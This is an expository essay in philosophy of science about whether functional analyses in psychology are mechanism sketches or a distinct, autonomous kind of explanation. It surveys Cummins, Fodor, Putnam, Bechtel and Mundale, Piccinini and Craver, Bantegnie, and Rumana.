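# Functional analyses as mechanism sketches and the autonomy of functional explanation

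## What are functional analysis and mechanistic explanation?

Functional analysis and mechanistic explanation are two ways of explaining what a complex system can do. A functional analysis breaks a capacity of the system, such as multiplying two numbers or recalling a list of words, into simpler capacities and describes how these work together, without naming the parts that have them. A mechanistic explanation names the parts and describes what they do and how their arrangement produces the result. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, reports that philosophers usually take explanation in cognitive psychology to be functional analysis and explanation in neuroscience to be mechanistic, so the relation between the two bears on how psychology and neuroscience fit together. The main question is whether knowing the steps by which a system does something, but not the parts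 that carry them out, gives us an explanation or only part of one.

### Functional analysis

The standard account of functional analysis comes from the philosopher Robert Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975). Cummins starts from dispositions. To say that sugar is disposed to dissolve is to claim that it would dissolve if someone put it in water. Not everything would, so something about sugar must explain the difference. He describes two ways of explaining it. One is to bring the behaviour under a general law. For example, some objects rise when a swimmer lets go of them under water. Each is less dense than water, so by Archimedes' principle the upward push on it exceeds its weight, and it rises. The law is enough to explain this behaviour, with no steps to describe.

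The other way is the one that matters for functional analysis. The scientist breaks a disposition *d* of a system into further dispositions *d₁ … dₙ*, which belong to the system or to its components, such that their "programmed" manifestation results in, or amounts to, a manifestation of *d*. By "programmed" Cummins means only that someone could write the organisation down as a program or flow chart, in which each box calls for one of the simpler dispositions. (He speaks of capacities rather than dispositions when he analyses them this way, and most later writers have followed him.)

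Cummins's example is an assembly line. A factory divides production into tasks, and each point on the line completes one. The line can make the product because the workers or machines can perform their tasks and do so in a certain order. An analysis of the line's capacity lists the tasks and their order. The analysis is the same whether a person or a machine performs a given task. Cummins points out that circuit diagrams work the same way, since each symbol stands for any physical object that has a certain capacity.

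In some cases the simpler capacities do not belong to any part of the system. A person who knows nothing about cooking can bake a cake by following a recipe because each instruction takes no special skill, and the whole person carries out each step. *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (Weiskopf 2011) draws attention to a psychological example from Cummins's later book (1983). When people walk towards a wall on which they see an afterimage, the image seems to shrink. Cummins analyses the capacity to see the image this way into capacities to determine whether an object is present, to determine the size of the retinal image and the distance to the object, and to compute an apparent size from these. His flow chart does not assign any of these capacities to a region of the eye or brain.

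On Cummins's account, an item has a function only relative to an analysis. An item *x* functions as a φ in a system *s*, relative to an account *A* of *s*'s capacity to ψ, just in case *x* can φ in *s* and *A* adequately explains the capacity to ψ partly by appeal to *x*'s capacity to φ. The heart both pumps and makes a noise, but we say it functions as a pump because physiologists explain the transport of food, oxygen and waste by its pumping and explain nothing comparable by its noise.

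Cummins raises a counterexample to his own account. Every part of the circulatory system makes a sound, the sounds combine into a general circulatory noise, and the beating of the heart explains why that noise can speed up or slow down. This analyses a capacity into simpler ones, but the analysis is worthless. Cummins replies that the value of an analysis is a matter of degree. An analysis is more valuable when the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the one they explain and differ from it in kind, because a more complex program is then needed to connect them. It takes a great deal of organisation to get from storing ones and zeros to solving logic problems, but hardly any to get from several noises to one. Cummins concedes that he can draw no sharp line between the two cases.

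### Mechanistic explanation

In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly bring about a change from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are things, such as molecules, and activities are what those things do, such as binding or pushing. On their view, describing the mechanism of a phenomenon explains it.

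One example of a mechanistic explanation describes how a channel in a nerve cell's membrane lets sodium ions in. A corkscrew-shaped stretch of the channel's protein carries evenly spaced positive charges. A change of voltage spreading along the cell repels these charges, which turns the corkscrew and opens a pore. Hairpin bends in the protein then move into the pore, and the arrangement of charges on them makes the pore selective for sodium. Sodium flows in and makes the inside of the cell more positive.

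The corkscrew's shape and the positions of its charges are structural properties. Such properties, which include size, location and connections, belong to the parts themselves rather than to what the parts do. Machamer and colleagues insist on them because entities can engage in their activities only if they have such properties. Someone who wrote only that a gate opens when the voltage changes, and that sodium then enters, would describe what happens at the membrane but leave out the structure.

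Later writers have adjusted the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a now common "minimal" version, on which a mechanism consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for a phenomenon. It omits "regularly" to include mechanisms that work only once. For Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005), in *Explanation*, a mechanism is a structure that performs a function by virtue of its parts, their operations and their organisation. They add that the mechanism explains nothing by itself, and that people explain by using models of it, such as diagrams, equations or plain descriptions. A model of a heart may leave out many details of the heart itself.

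A request for a mechanism can also mean two things, according to the entry on mechanistic explanation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. It can be a request for a causal history, as in "How do children develop the ability to recall episodes from their lives?" It can also be a request for a constitutive explanation, which describes what goes on inside a system that already has the ability, as in "How do people encode such episodes?" If functional analysis competes with mechanistic explanation at all, it competes with the constitutive kind.

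### Two scales for grading models

Mechanists grade their models on two scales, one for how complete a model is and one for how well the evidence supports it.

The scale of completeness begins with the mechanism sketch, a description of a mechanism with gaps or placeholder terms still to fill in. Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, gives "encode", "process" and "represent" as typical placeholders. Such terms are harmless as reminders of work to be done, but harmful once people forget that they stand for unknown processes. A mechanism schema is an abstract description whose blanks scientists can already fill with known parts and activities, such as the scheme from DNA to RNA to protein. An ideally complete model would include everything relevant to every aspect of the phenomenon. Craver grants that few if any models are this complete, and that such a model would be too unwieldy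 to use or learn from. The detail needed also depends on the field. Machamer and colleagues observe that researchers in each field stop at parts they consider unproblematic, and that molecular biologists seldom go down to quantum physics to discuss a chemical bond.

The scale of evidence runs from how-possibly models, through how-plausibly models, to how-actually models. A how-possibly model is a conjecture about how a system might work. Craver's example is a programmer who simulates aspects of vision in LISP, a programming language, without assuming that the brain carries out LISP's basic operations. A how-actually model is a well-supported account of how the system does work. Craver words this slightly differently, calling a model how-actually when it describes the real components. Weiskopf objects that any one of several rival guesses may happen to be true, but it remains a guess until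 evidence favours it over the others. He concludes that confirmation moves a model along the scale. That seems right as an account of how scientists come to move a model up the scale, whichever definition of "how-actually" one prefers.

Two diagrams of protein synthesis, both reproduced by Machamer and colleagues, show that a model can rank high on one scale and low on the other. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew the supply of energy, the activation of the amino acids and the particles in the cell where proteins form. His diagram got the energy source and the site right, but it left out the crucial step that puts the amino acids in order. James Watson's scheme of 1954 included that step but got it wrong. Watson proposed that RNA contains holes of various shapes, that each sort of amino acid fits its own sort of hole, and that the order of the holes therefore fixes the order of the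 protein. The idea was plausible and agreed with what biologists then knew, but they soon found that the RNA of ribosomes, where most of a cell's RNA sits, hardly varies between species whose DNA varies a great deal, so holes in it could not account for the variety of proteins.

Weiskopf complains that talk of "sketches" tends to blur this difference between omission and error. He separates a model's grain, or how finely it divides the system, from its correctness. A neuroscientist who treats the hippocampus (a brain structure important for memory) as three connected regions uses a coarser model than one who lists its cell types and layers, but the coarser model can be just as correct.

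Functional analyses can also move along the scale of evidence. Suppose a psychologist breaks down a child's ability to do division into the abilities to copy numbers, multiply, add and so on. Weiskopf, following Cummins, holds that each of these abilities needs independent support, which separate tests of the child's copying and adding could supply. The analysis would then be better confirmed, even though nobody had learned anything about the child's brain. The dispute is over whether it would still be a sketch.

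### Distinctness and autonomy

In the blog post *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini described the received view that functional analysis is "distinct and autonomous" from mechanistic explanation. Distinctness and autonomy are separate theses, and a philosopher can hold one without the other.

Distinctness is the thesis that functional analysis and mechanistic explanation are different kinds of explanation. Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, deny it because they take functional analyses to be mechanism sketches, which leave out some of the mechanism's structure. The thesis is only as clear as the notion of a kind of explanation, and Rumana shows how much depends on that notion. If we sort explanations by what they represent, two explanations are of the same kind when they represent the same sort of dependence in the world. If we sort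 them by their formalism, differential equations and a labelled diagram may count as different kinds even when they describe the same parts.

Autonomy is the thesis that functional explanation is independent of mechanistic explanation. Its defenders, including Jerry Fodor, have often appealed to multiple realization, the idea that different kinds of structure can carry out the same function. For example, an artificial pump can circulate a patient's blood as a heart does. Cummins thought it plausible that a person and a machine might solve a problem in ways that call for substantially the same explanation. He thought this implausible for a bell and a synthesizer that make the same sound, because the bell has no organization of simpler capacities that the synthesizer could share.

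"Independent" can mean at least three things here, and arguments for one of them do not automatically carry over to the others.

A functional analysis has autonomous explanatory force if it explains even without mechanistic detail. Barrett (2014) defends this autonomy in *Functional analysis and mechanistic explanation*, holding that psychological explanations can have explanatory force even when nothing is known about the neurological details.

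Autonomy in evidence means that researchers can find out whether a functional analysis is true without help from neuroscience. For example, psychologists have long inferred how a mental process is organised from how long people take to do a task under different conditions.

Autonomy in vocabulary means that the terms of the analysis need not map onto parts of the system. "Stirring," for example, does not name a part of the cook's anatomy. *The Explanatory Autonomy of Cognitive Models* describes psychological and neuroscientific models as using different explanatory primitives and being tested by different methods, so its claim covers both vocabulary and evidence.

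An explanation can have one of these kinds of autonomy without another. A psychologist might grant that only brain recordings could decide between two analyses of memory, yet maintain that the true one explains memory without mentioning neurons. On this view, the analysis has autonomy in explanatory force but not in evidence. Another psychologist might establish a model from reaction times alone and later discover that every box in it corresponds to a brain region. This model has autonomy in evidence but not in vocabulary.

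### Marr's levels and artificial neural networks

A scheme that the vision scientist David Marr set out in 1982 often informs these arguments. Marr described a single system at three levels: the mathematical function it computes, the algorithm it uses to compute that function, and the hardware that carries out the algorithm. For example, a slide rule multiplies by adding lengths on logarithmic scales. Craver remarks that most people do not multiply this way. They work digit by digit and carry, so they compute the same function with a different algorithm, which a silicon chip could also run. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that Marr insisted that the computational level is independent of the details of implementation, while others insist just as firmly that judging a computational explanation requires looking at lower-level mechanisms.

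A behavioural description states which outputs a system produces for which inputs, including its mistakes, so it would include the wrong answers of a child who forgets to carry. An algorithmic description states the steps and intermediate quantities by which the system gets from input to output. Functional analyses in psychology are commonly algorithmic.

All of these descriptions can apply to an artificial neural network, the kind of program on which today's language models run. A network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. It sends the result, called its activation, to other units. During training, a computer runs the network on many examples, measures how far its outputs fall short of a target,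 and repeatedly changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. Early advocates of such networks, as Craver recalls, compared the units to neurons and the changes of weight to changes at the synapses, though later debate showed how distant the comparison was. After training, engineers can read every weight and activation and still be unable to say by what steps the network reaches its answers. Interpretability researchers look for those steps, unlike a psychologist with a flow chart, who already has the steps but lacks the parts. They record activations, alter or delete some of them, and observe the effect on the output, often hoping to isolate a circuit, a subset of the units and connections that carries out a particular computation.

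## Why did Fodor and Cummins think functional explanation independent of mechanism?

Fodor and Cummins both thought that neuroscience could not replace psychology, but for different reasons. Fodor argued from multiple realization. If very different physical things can share a psychological property, then no law about one kind of physical thing can replace a law about that property. Cummins argued that analysing a capacity is a separate task from finding out what carries it out. Philosophers often add Hilary Putnam's example of a peg and a board, which suggests that leaving out physical detail can improve an explanation.

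### Fodor's argument from multiple realization

In the 1960s, Putnam used multiple realization to argue against the view that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* summarizes his argument in two premises: distinct physical kinds can realize any mental kind, and a kind with several possible realizers is not identical to any one of them. In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) made a similar argument against reducing the special sciences to physics. These are all the sciences other than basic physics, such as economics, geology and psychology, and many philosophers expected their theories to reduce to physics eventually.

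Suppose a special science has the law *S₁x → S₂x*, meaning that situations of kind *S₁* bring about situations of kind *S₂*. According to Fodor, reducing this law to physics requires a physical law, *P₁x → P₂x*, and two "bridge laws", *S₁x ↔ P₁x* and *S₂x ↔ P₂x*, which pair each kind in the special science with a kind in physics. The original law then follows from the physical law and the bridge laws.

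Fodor uses "kind" to mean, roughly, a property that figures in the laws of some science. Most properties do not. For example, many events involve moving something to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no science has a law about them under that description.

Fodor then asks whether the bridge laws are likely to exist, using money as his example. Gresham's law is, roughly, that people spend bad money and hoard good money. A monetary exchange can involve strings of wampum (shell beads), dollar bills or a signed cheque. Each exchange is a physical event, but a physical description that covered them all would be a long list of unrelated alternatives. The bridge law would also have to cover every form of money that people could have used but never did, because a law must hold for possible cases as well as actual ones. Fodor grants that monetary exchange could turn out to match a single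 physical kind, but says this would be "an accident on a cosmic scale".

A reductionist could accept the list and write the bridge as *S₁x ↔ P₁x or P₂x or … or Pₙx*. Fodor agrees that such a statement may be true but denies that it is a law, because the list on the right is not a kind in physics. He considers the objection that if a physical law leads from each item on the list for *S₁* to some item on the list for *S₂*, we can join these laws into one long statement that leads from the first list to the second, and this statement should be a law too. Fodor replies with an example. It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, and it is a law that friction causes heat. It follows that if there is either sunlight on green plants or friction, there will be either carbohydrates or heat, but he does not think this is a law. He admits that nobody is forced to agree,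 but anyone who disagrees can no longer say that kinds are the properties that figure in laws.

Fodor thought psychology was in much the same position as economics. In 1974 he saw no firm evidence of more than a crude match between types of psychological and neurological states, and he thought it quite possible that the nervous system reaches the same psychological end by many different means. He also thought it increasingly likely that automata without neurons could satisfy psychological descriptions. If so, no law could match a psychological kind to a neurological kind, even if the two happened to coincide in every living animal.

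Fodor still takes mental events to be physical, since he accepts "token physicalism", the view that every event the sciences talk about is a physical event. He also gives mechanistic explanation a large role. The main point of reduction, he says, is to describe the physical mechanisms by which events conform to the laws of the special sciences, and scientists can do this even where the mechanisms differ from case to case. These mechanisms also explain exceptions to the laws. When a person's behaviour departs from a psychological law for physiological reasons that don't matter to psychological theory, we look to physiology for the explanation.

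In *Psychological Explanation* (1968), Fodor divided the explanation of behaviour into two phases. In the first, psychologists characterise inner states and processes by what they do in producing behaviour. In the second, researchers find out which systems in the body have those functions. Fodor draws a comparison with a car engine. To call something a valve lifter is to say what it does in the engine, and a camshaft is one thing that can do it. Taking the camshaft apart would show us what it is made of, but not what makes it a valve lifter.

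So the mechanists agree with what Fodor says in these texts more than the slogan "autonomy" suggests. Fodor rejects the idea that psychologists must classify things as neurologists do, and the idea that we have psychology only because brains are hard to observe. If the functional organisation of the nervous system cuts across its anatomy, we would still need psychology even if we could observe every brain completely, because neurology would not contain the kinds that psychology needs.

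The weakest step is Fodor's claim that a bridge from a kind to a list is useless for reduction. The philosopher Ned Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, questions this. If a lower-level law explains each case of the higher-level law, then in one sense we have reduced it, and Fodor gives no clear reason for insisting on another sense. Block does find a reason to distrust lists in the work of Jaegwon Kim. Suppose that ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with arthritis. This supports the claim that it will help the next person with arthritis. All 50,000 also have "arthritis or lupus", but their records are no evidence about whether the drug helps people with lupus. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, uses the point against Fodor, arguing that a psychological kind that always goes with such a mixed list should be no better than the list at supporting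 generalisations.

In *Special sciences: Still autonomous after all these years*, Fodor (1997) replied that the sciences do find reliable regularities in things whose physical make-up varies greatly. He admitted that he did not know why the world is like this. In *Why is there anything except physics?*, Loewer (2009) thinks Fodor wavers between an epistemological autonomy, which concerns what we can know or state, and a metaphysical one, which concerns what the laws depend on. Fodor leans towards the metaphysical claim in the 1974 paper, since he says there that special sciences exist because of how the world is put together.

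### Putnam's peg

In 1975 Putnam described a board with two holes, a round one 1 inch across and a square one 1 inch wide. A rigid square peg 15/16 inch wide goes through the square hole but not the round one, because the diagonal of the peg's face is √2 × 15/16, or about 1.33 inches, and no two points in the round hole are more than 1 inch apart. If someone pushes the peg straight at the round hole, its corners hit the board whichever way it is turned. This happens whether the peg is steel or oak, provided that neither the peg nor the board gives way.

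Someone with enough computing power could instead start from the position and velocity of every particle in the peg and the board, and deduce that the peg never gets through. Putnam thought this a terrible explanation, if it was one at all. It hides the two relevant facts, the shapes and the rigidity, among many irrelevant ones, and it would not apply to another peg.

Block, whose example is a round peg and a square hole, is more even-handed. The geometrical account is more general in one way, since it covers glass, which has no crystal lattice, as well as metal and wood. But only the particle account explains why this peg is rigid, and it also covers cases where the peg crumbles or the board splits.

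The example shows that an explanation can leave out a great deal of physical detail without being any worse, but not that it can leave out structure, because width, shape and rigidity are structural properties. We explain why the peg sticks by naming two parts, giving their sizes and saying how they meet, which looks very much like a simple mechanistic explanation. A mechanist can accept all of this, since Machamer and colleagues already allow researchers to stop at parts that people in their field consider unproblematic, as carpenters consider rigid wood.

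Another of Block's examples comes closer to functional analysis. In it, a computer makes an error because of a fault in its program. That explanation holds for every machine that runs the program, whatever its hardware. The steps of a program are also not parts of a machine in the way that the peg is part of Putnam's setup. But vibration can cause errors too, and we can explain those only by looking at the hardware.

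### Cummins on capacities and how systems have them

Fodor's argument is about laws, but Cummins came to think that psychologists should not look to laws for explanations. His 1975 paper had allowed that a general law could explain why a submerged object rises. By 2000, in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, he held that laws describe only what happens, not how or why. In the McGurk effect, for example, people hear the consonant that a speaker's mouth appears to make. Citing the effect doesn't explain why someone misheard a syllable, because "the McGurk effect" is just the name for what happened.

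He supports this by separating explanation from prediction. Sailors used tables to predict the tides for centuries before Newton explained them, and Newton's explanation did not improve the predictions. We understand well enough why a falling leaf swirls, but trying to predict its path would be hopeless.

On this view, psychological laws, which psychologists usually call "effects", themselves need explaining. But psychologists mainly want to explain capacities, such as seeing depth, learning a language or making plans. Many effects are only by-products of how a system exercises a capacity, as when a system multiplies by a method that takes longer for larger numbers.

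To explain a capacity, we analyse it into simpler ones. In his 1983 book, Cummins distinguished this task from that of saying how the analysis is instantiated, or how a particular system comes to have the simpler capacities. In a later paper he similarly distinguished functional analysis, which breaks down the capacity, from "componential analysis", which breaks down the system. On an assembly line the two analyses match because each station has its own task, but in a computer they don't. A program for checking spelling might look up each word in a list and mark the words it fails to find. No single transistor looks up words; each only switches a current on and off, which is not a step in checking spelling.

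Cummins infers that a functional analysis is an analysis of the capacity itself and not of any system that has it. It therefore puts only very indirect limits on what the system's parts can be.

Cummins's argument does not depend on multiple realization. If biologists proved that only human brain tissue could ever support the capacity to recall a list of words, Fodor would lose much of his case against pairing psychological kinds with neurological ones. Cummins's argument would still hold, because describing the steps by which people recall the list would remain a different task from identifying the cells involved.

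### Is multiple realization common?

Fodor's argument depends more on empirical facts. Bechtel and Mundale (1999), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, argue that multiple realization looks common only because philosophers describe minds coarsely and brains finely. Putnam's example was hunger, which he ascribed to both humans and octopuses. If we count any state that makes an animal look for food as hunger, humans and octopuses share that mental state despite having obviously different brains. But they also differ in which foods they look for, how they look and when. If we describe hunger as finely as we describe the brains, the mental states differ too. If we instead describe the brains as coarsely as we describe hunger, the brain states may well count as the same.

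Bechtel and Mundale also argue that neuroscientists already work with coarse descriptions of the brain. The 1997 conference version of their paper gives the example of Korbinian Brodmann, who mapped the human cortex in the early twentieth century. Brodmann studied 55 species from 11 orders of mammals and gave the same number to areas he thought corresponded. Researchers who use brain scans also average the results from many people. This should blur the results if each person's brain did the task in a different place, but the results remain clear after averaging.

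Sungsu Kim (2002) replies in *Testing Multiple Realizability* that Bechtel and Mundale use the wrong evidence. They rely on homologous traits, which we should expect to work alike because species inherited them from a common ancestor. A better test would use traits that serve the same function but evolved separately. Kenneth Aizawa argues in a comment on the blog post *Brain lesions and multiple realization* that a function can have the same location in everyone without having the same realization. For instance, two people may use the same region to recognise faces while the cells inside it work differently.

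There is also some positive evidence for multiple realization. Richardson (2009), in *Multiple realization and methodological pluralism*, reviews cases in which the brain reorganises in connection with language disorders. If a patient keeps an ability after such a change, different tissue is doing the same job. Figdor (2010), in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions*, argues that neuroscientists have proposed a biological notion of multiple realization as an alternative to matching each structure with one function.

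Bechtel and Mundale's objection works well against the octopus example, because nobody can establish multiple realization just by noting that two brains look different. But describing psychological and brain states at the same level of detail does not guarantee that they pair one-to-one. In the recovery of lost abilities, for example, a fairly specific capacity seems to outlast its original realizer. Their conclusion also covers only living things, as they acknowledge, so it does not apply to Fodor's automata.

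### Which kind of autonomy do these arguments support?

Fodor's argument mainly supports autonomy in vocabulary. Rosenberg (2001), in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, reports a widespread view that a discipline is autonomous when its classifications are "substrate neutral", meaning they ignore what things are made of. This fairly describes how economists classify money, and Fodor gives good reasons to think that psychologists may classify mental states the same way.

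To establish autonomy in explanatory force, Fodor must also assume that we explain an event when we bring it under a law. If Cummins is right that laws only describe what happens, Fodor has shown that psychology may have its own generalisations, but not that it has its own explanations.

Fodor also claims that a generalisation is often equally well confirmed whether or not the events it covers have anything physical in common. That may be true of Gresham's law. But even if humans and octopuses realize hunger differently, studies of human brains could still help us choose between two analyses of human hunger.

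Bechtel and Mundale describe a case in which anatomy did help. In the early 1980s Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin relied largely on studies of brain damage in monkeys to divide the visual system into two pathways. One deals with what an object is like, including its size, colour and shape, and the other with where things are. Monkeys with damage to part of the second pathway could not use a landmark to choose the right place to respond. Later work showed that the two pathways are much more interconnected than this division suggests. Still, Bechtel and Mundale think it unlikely that anyone would have proposed the division from behaviour alone.

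Putnam's peg example supports autonomy in explanatory force, but only from the finer details of structure. Cummins's argument, if it works, supports autonomy in both explanatory force and vocabulary, because a functional analysis would explain how a system exercises a capacity even though the steps in the analysis match none of the system's parts.

However, Cummins does not claim that functional explanation is independent of evidence about mechanism. He says that a complete theory of a capacity must eventually show how the system realizes it, and that the analysis must end in simple capacities that we can explain by examining the system. Otherwise "we have no reason to suppose we have analyzed the capacity" as that system has it. A programmer may find a way to compute depth from two flat images, but that does not show that the brain does it the same way.

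## How do Piccinini and Craver argue that functional analyses are mechanism sketches?

Piccinini and Craver argue that a functional analysis of a capacity is a partial description of a mechanism, and that it becomes a full mechanistic explanation once researchers fill in the missing structure.

Piccinini and Craver argue that functional analysis is a kind of mechanistic explanation. They take this to refute both distinctness, the thesis that the two are different kinds of explanation, and autonomy, the thesis that functional analysis is independent of mechanistic explanation. According to Barberis (2013), in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, Piccinini and Craver hold that autonomy implies distinctness, since functional analysis could hardly be independent of mechanistic explanation if it were one form of it. Distinctness doesn't imply autonomy, because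 two different kinds of explanation could still depend on each other.

Philosophers generally assume that psychological explanation is functional. Piccinini and Craver argue that if functional analyses are mechanism sketches, and mechanism sketches are incomplete mechanistic explanations, then psychological explanations are mechanistic. This argument depends almost entirely on the claim that functional analyses are sketches. They apply it only to explanations of capacities, such as the ability to recognise faces, and not to explanations of behaviour by its preceding causes.

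### Three kinds of functional analysis

Piccinini and Craver divide functional analysis into task analysis, analysis by internal states, and "boxology", their name for box-and-arrow models. Bantegnie (2020), in *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question*, gives an example of each. A task analysis breaks a capacity of a whole system into simpler capacities of the same system. For example, it breaks following a recipe into reading, recognising the ingredients and so on. An analysis by internal states mentions states that we identify by what they do, as when we say a woman waved because she wanted to greet a friend and believed the friend would see her. A box-and-arrow model divides the system into components that we identify only by what they do. A model of face recognition might have a box for the component that stores the faces a person has seen, and arrows showing where the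 information goes next.

Piccinini and Craver look for a commitment to parts in all three kinds of functional analysis. Against those who hold that functional analysis is distinct from mechanistic explanation, they argue each time that the analysis is a sketch of a mechanism if it commits us to parts, and otherwise doesn't explain anything. A task analysis without that commitment, they write, is "no explanation at all".

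### Task analysis and the general-purpose computer

The commitment is hardest to see in a task analysis, because the whole system has all the simpler capacities. Piccinini and Craver argue that a simpler capacity helps to explain the complex one only if specific components, or specific configurations of components, have it. Otherwise we can't tell whether the analysis describes how the system works, divides the capacity arbitrarily, or describes a way the system could have worked but doesn't.

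For example, we could divide the capacity to walk a mile into the capacity to walk the first half and the capacity to walk the second half. This partition is arbitrary and teaches us nothing about walking. Cummins can reject it without mentioning parts, just as he rejected the analysis of circulatory noise, because walking half a mile is so much like walking a mile. He has more trouble with an analysis that is ingenious but false. Two programs could divide up a capacity equally well even though the system follows only one of them. Piccinini and Craver are right that something about the system has to make one analysis correct, and Cummins agrees.

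Some task analyses also predict behaviour very well. A commenter on Piccinini's blog post *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches* gave the example of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's work on puzzles in which letters stand for digits. According to the commenter, their model predicts with around 90% accuracy how people will tackle such a puzzle, which would be a striking coincidence if the model explained nothing. The commenter added that a pure task analysis explains only the stages of the task, their order and the result.

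A general-purpose computer seems to be a counterexample to the claim about components. The same parts can carry out the steps for checking spelling and then the different steps for playing chess, so the steps don't seem to belong to the parts.

Piccinini's paper on computation suggests a reply. He analyses a computer into processors, memory units, and input and output devices, and then analyses these into smaller parts such as registers and circuits. These parts also account for the program, since the memory holds it and the processor responds to its instructions one after another. When the computer looks up a word, the processor and memory do it together over a great many operations. They are therefore a configuration of parts, which is all that Piccinini and Craver require.

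But this reply makes the commitment to parts rather weak. If a "configuration" can be the whole processor and memory working over millions of operations, then any physical system with a capacity has some configuration with that capacity. Cummins never denied this, only that each step needs its own part. So the claim about parts is false of computers if it requires a separate part for each step. If it requires only some configuration, both sides accept it, but they still disagree about whether an analysis that doesn't specify the configuration is unfinished.

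### Internal states

The second kind of analysis describes states rather than steps. Suppose a vending machine sells drinks for two coins. The first coin produces nothing and the second produces a drink. We can explain this by saying that the first coin puts the machine into a state in which it needs only one more. Piccinini and Craver argue that an internal state like this must be a state of some component, which in the vending machine could be the position of a lever or the contents of a memory cell. They add that without this commitment, we can't distinguish an explanation from a model that only predicts what the system will do. For instance, a table of coins and drinks would predict the machine's behaviour perfectly.

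Bantegnie agrees that such states belong to components, but thinks that this makes them irrelevant to the argument. A capacity persists when states change. The machine can sell drinks whether or not someone has just put in a coin, so its current state can't explain why it has that capacity. To explain the capacity, we need the component that can be in either state. Bantegnie concludes that analyses by internal states explain actions, whereas Piccinini and Craver set out to discuss capacities.

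Bantegnie also excludes task analyses. They ascribe simpler capacities to the whole system, while mechanistic explanations ascribe them to its parts. Task analyses also explain only complex capacities, because simple ones can't be broken down further, while mechanistic explanations cover both simple and complex ones. Bantegnie calls this a mild departure from Piccinini and Craver, on the grounds that box-and-arrow models can explain every capacity. But the departure concedes quite a lot to Cummins, who explains a cook's capacity by the recipe steps she carries out herself. If Bantegnie is right, that explanation differs in kind from a mechanistic one.

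### Box-and-arrow models and the camshaft

The mechanists' case is easier for box-and-arrow models, which already represent components. Such a model leaves out what the components are made of, where they are and how they connect. In the face recognition example, a neuroscientist might fill in the box for stored faces by finding that part of the fusiform face area, a brain region, stores them.

A component's function limits what structure it can have, even in the case of Fodor's valve lifter, which seems to show that we can identify a component by its function alone. A valve lifter has to be rigid enough to push the valves, sit where it can reach them, and move in time with the engine. A camshaft meets these conditions and so might several other devices, but a sponge would not. Structural explanations also depend on function. An engineer who describes the shape of a camshaft in great detail,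 but doesn't mention that it lifts valves, has not explained how the engine works.

This fits the mechanists' view, since Piccinini and Craver say that a mechanistic explanation includes both the functional and structural properties of components. So someone who describes only the valve lifter's function has given part of a mechanistic explanation. Piccinini and Craver also think psychologists will produce better models if they have to satisfy mechanistic constraints than if they accept any box-and-arrow model that fits the data. Barrett and the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro think behavioural evidence can help more in choosing between such models than this suggests, and Weiskopf denies that the boxes must correspond to parts.

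### What they grant to psychology

Piccinini and Craver accept multiple realization, so it does not worry them much. As Barberis reports, they allow that different neural structures can realize the same functional component. They also allow that a person may use entirely different sets of neural structures to exercise the same capacity at different times, and that a component may be too spread out in the brain for researchers to assign it a location.

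So one sketch can have several completions. A diagram of the circulation with a box marked "pump" applies both to a patient with a heart and to a patient with an artificial pump, although the missing details differ. This is a good reply to the view that multiple realization makes functional explanations entirely independent of mechanisms. It is less effective against Fodor's main argument that psychology may need kinds that neurology lacks.

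Piccinini and Craver also let psychologists choose which phenomena to explain, which experiments to run, which concepts to use and exactly how to let evidence from neighbouring fields constrain their work. Barberis thinks that this already makes functional modelling "quite autonomous". It does give psychology some autonomy in vocabulary. But Piccinini and Craver deny that psychology has autonomy in explanatory force, because they think a functional explanation stays incomplete until someone adds the structure. They also deny that it has autonomy in evidence, because they think findings about the brain directly constrain psychological models.

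### Rumana's version of the argument

The camshaft example shows that function and structure depend on each other, but it doesn't follow that we have to describe them together. Every dance needs dancers, but a choreographer can write down the steps without saying who will perform them. Rumana tries to find a version of the argument that avoids this objection.

Rumana begins with the premise that functional analyses and mechanistic explanations represent the same kind of dependencies, meaning that they describe the same sort of thing on which behaviour depends. The conclusion is that they are the same kind of explanation. Reaching that conclusion requires a further premise about what makes two explanations the same in kind, and Rumana considers two candidates.

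Explanations can be classified by the dependencies they represent using either a conditional or a biconditional principle. On the conditional, two explanations belong to the same kind if they represent the same kind of dependencies, which allows us to sort explanations in other ways as well, such as by their formalism. On the biconditional, they belong to the same kind if, and *only if*, they represent the same kind of dependencies, which makes the other ways of sorting irrelevant, or at least less important. Rumana thinks that Piccinini and Craver rely on the biconditional, because they seem to hold that a model explains because of the dependencies it represents. She is sympathetic to this view but uses only the conditional, since the biconditional is controversial and the conditional is enough to reach the conclusion.

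Rumana's conclusion is also weaker than Piccinini and Craver's. They say that functional analyses are incomplete mechanistic explanations, and not the other way round. She sets this claim aside and defends only the claim that functional analyses and mechanistic explanations belong to the same kind.

The main premise still needs support, because functional analyses seem to represent only what happens, while mechanistic explanations also represent the objects involved. One defence uses Kim's argument about jade. The minerals jadeite and nephrite both count as jade and share properties such as their toughness and the green light they scatter, but they are different kinds of object with different causal powers. Kim infers that we can't safely extend a generalisation from one to the other. If this is right, generalisations about functions hold only for particular kinds of object, even when we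 don't mention the objects.

Rumana prefers to narrow the argument. She accepts that a generalisation about behaviour may hold across people or species whose parts differ, and that this is a good reason to leave the parts out. But that reason doesn't apply when we explain what one individual did on one occasion, because the explanation doesn't have to fit anyone else. Her first restriction therefore limits the argument to single behaviours.

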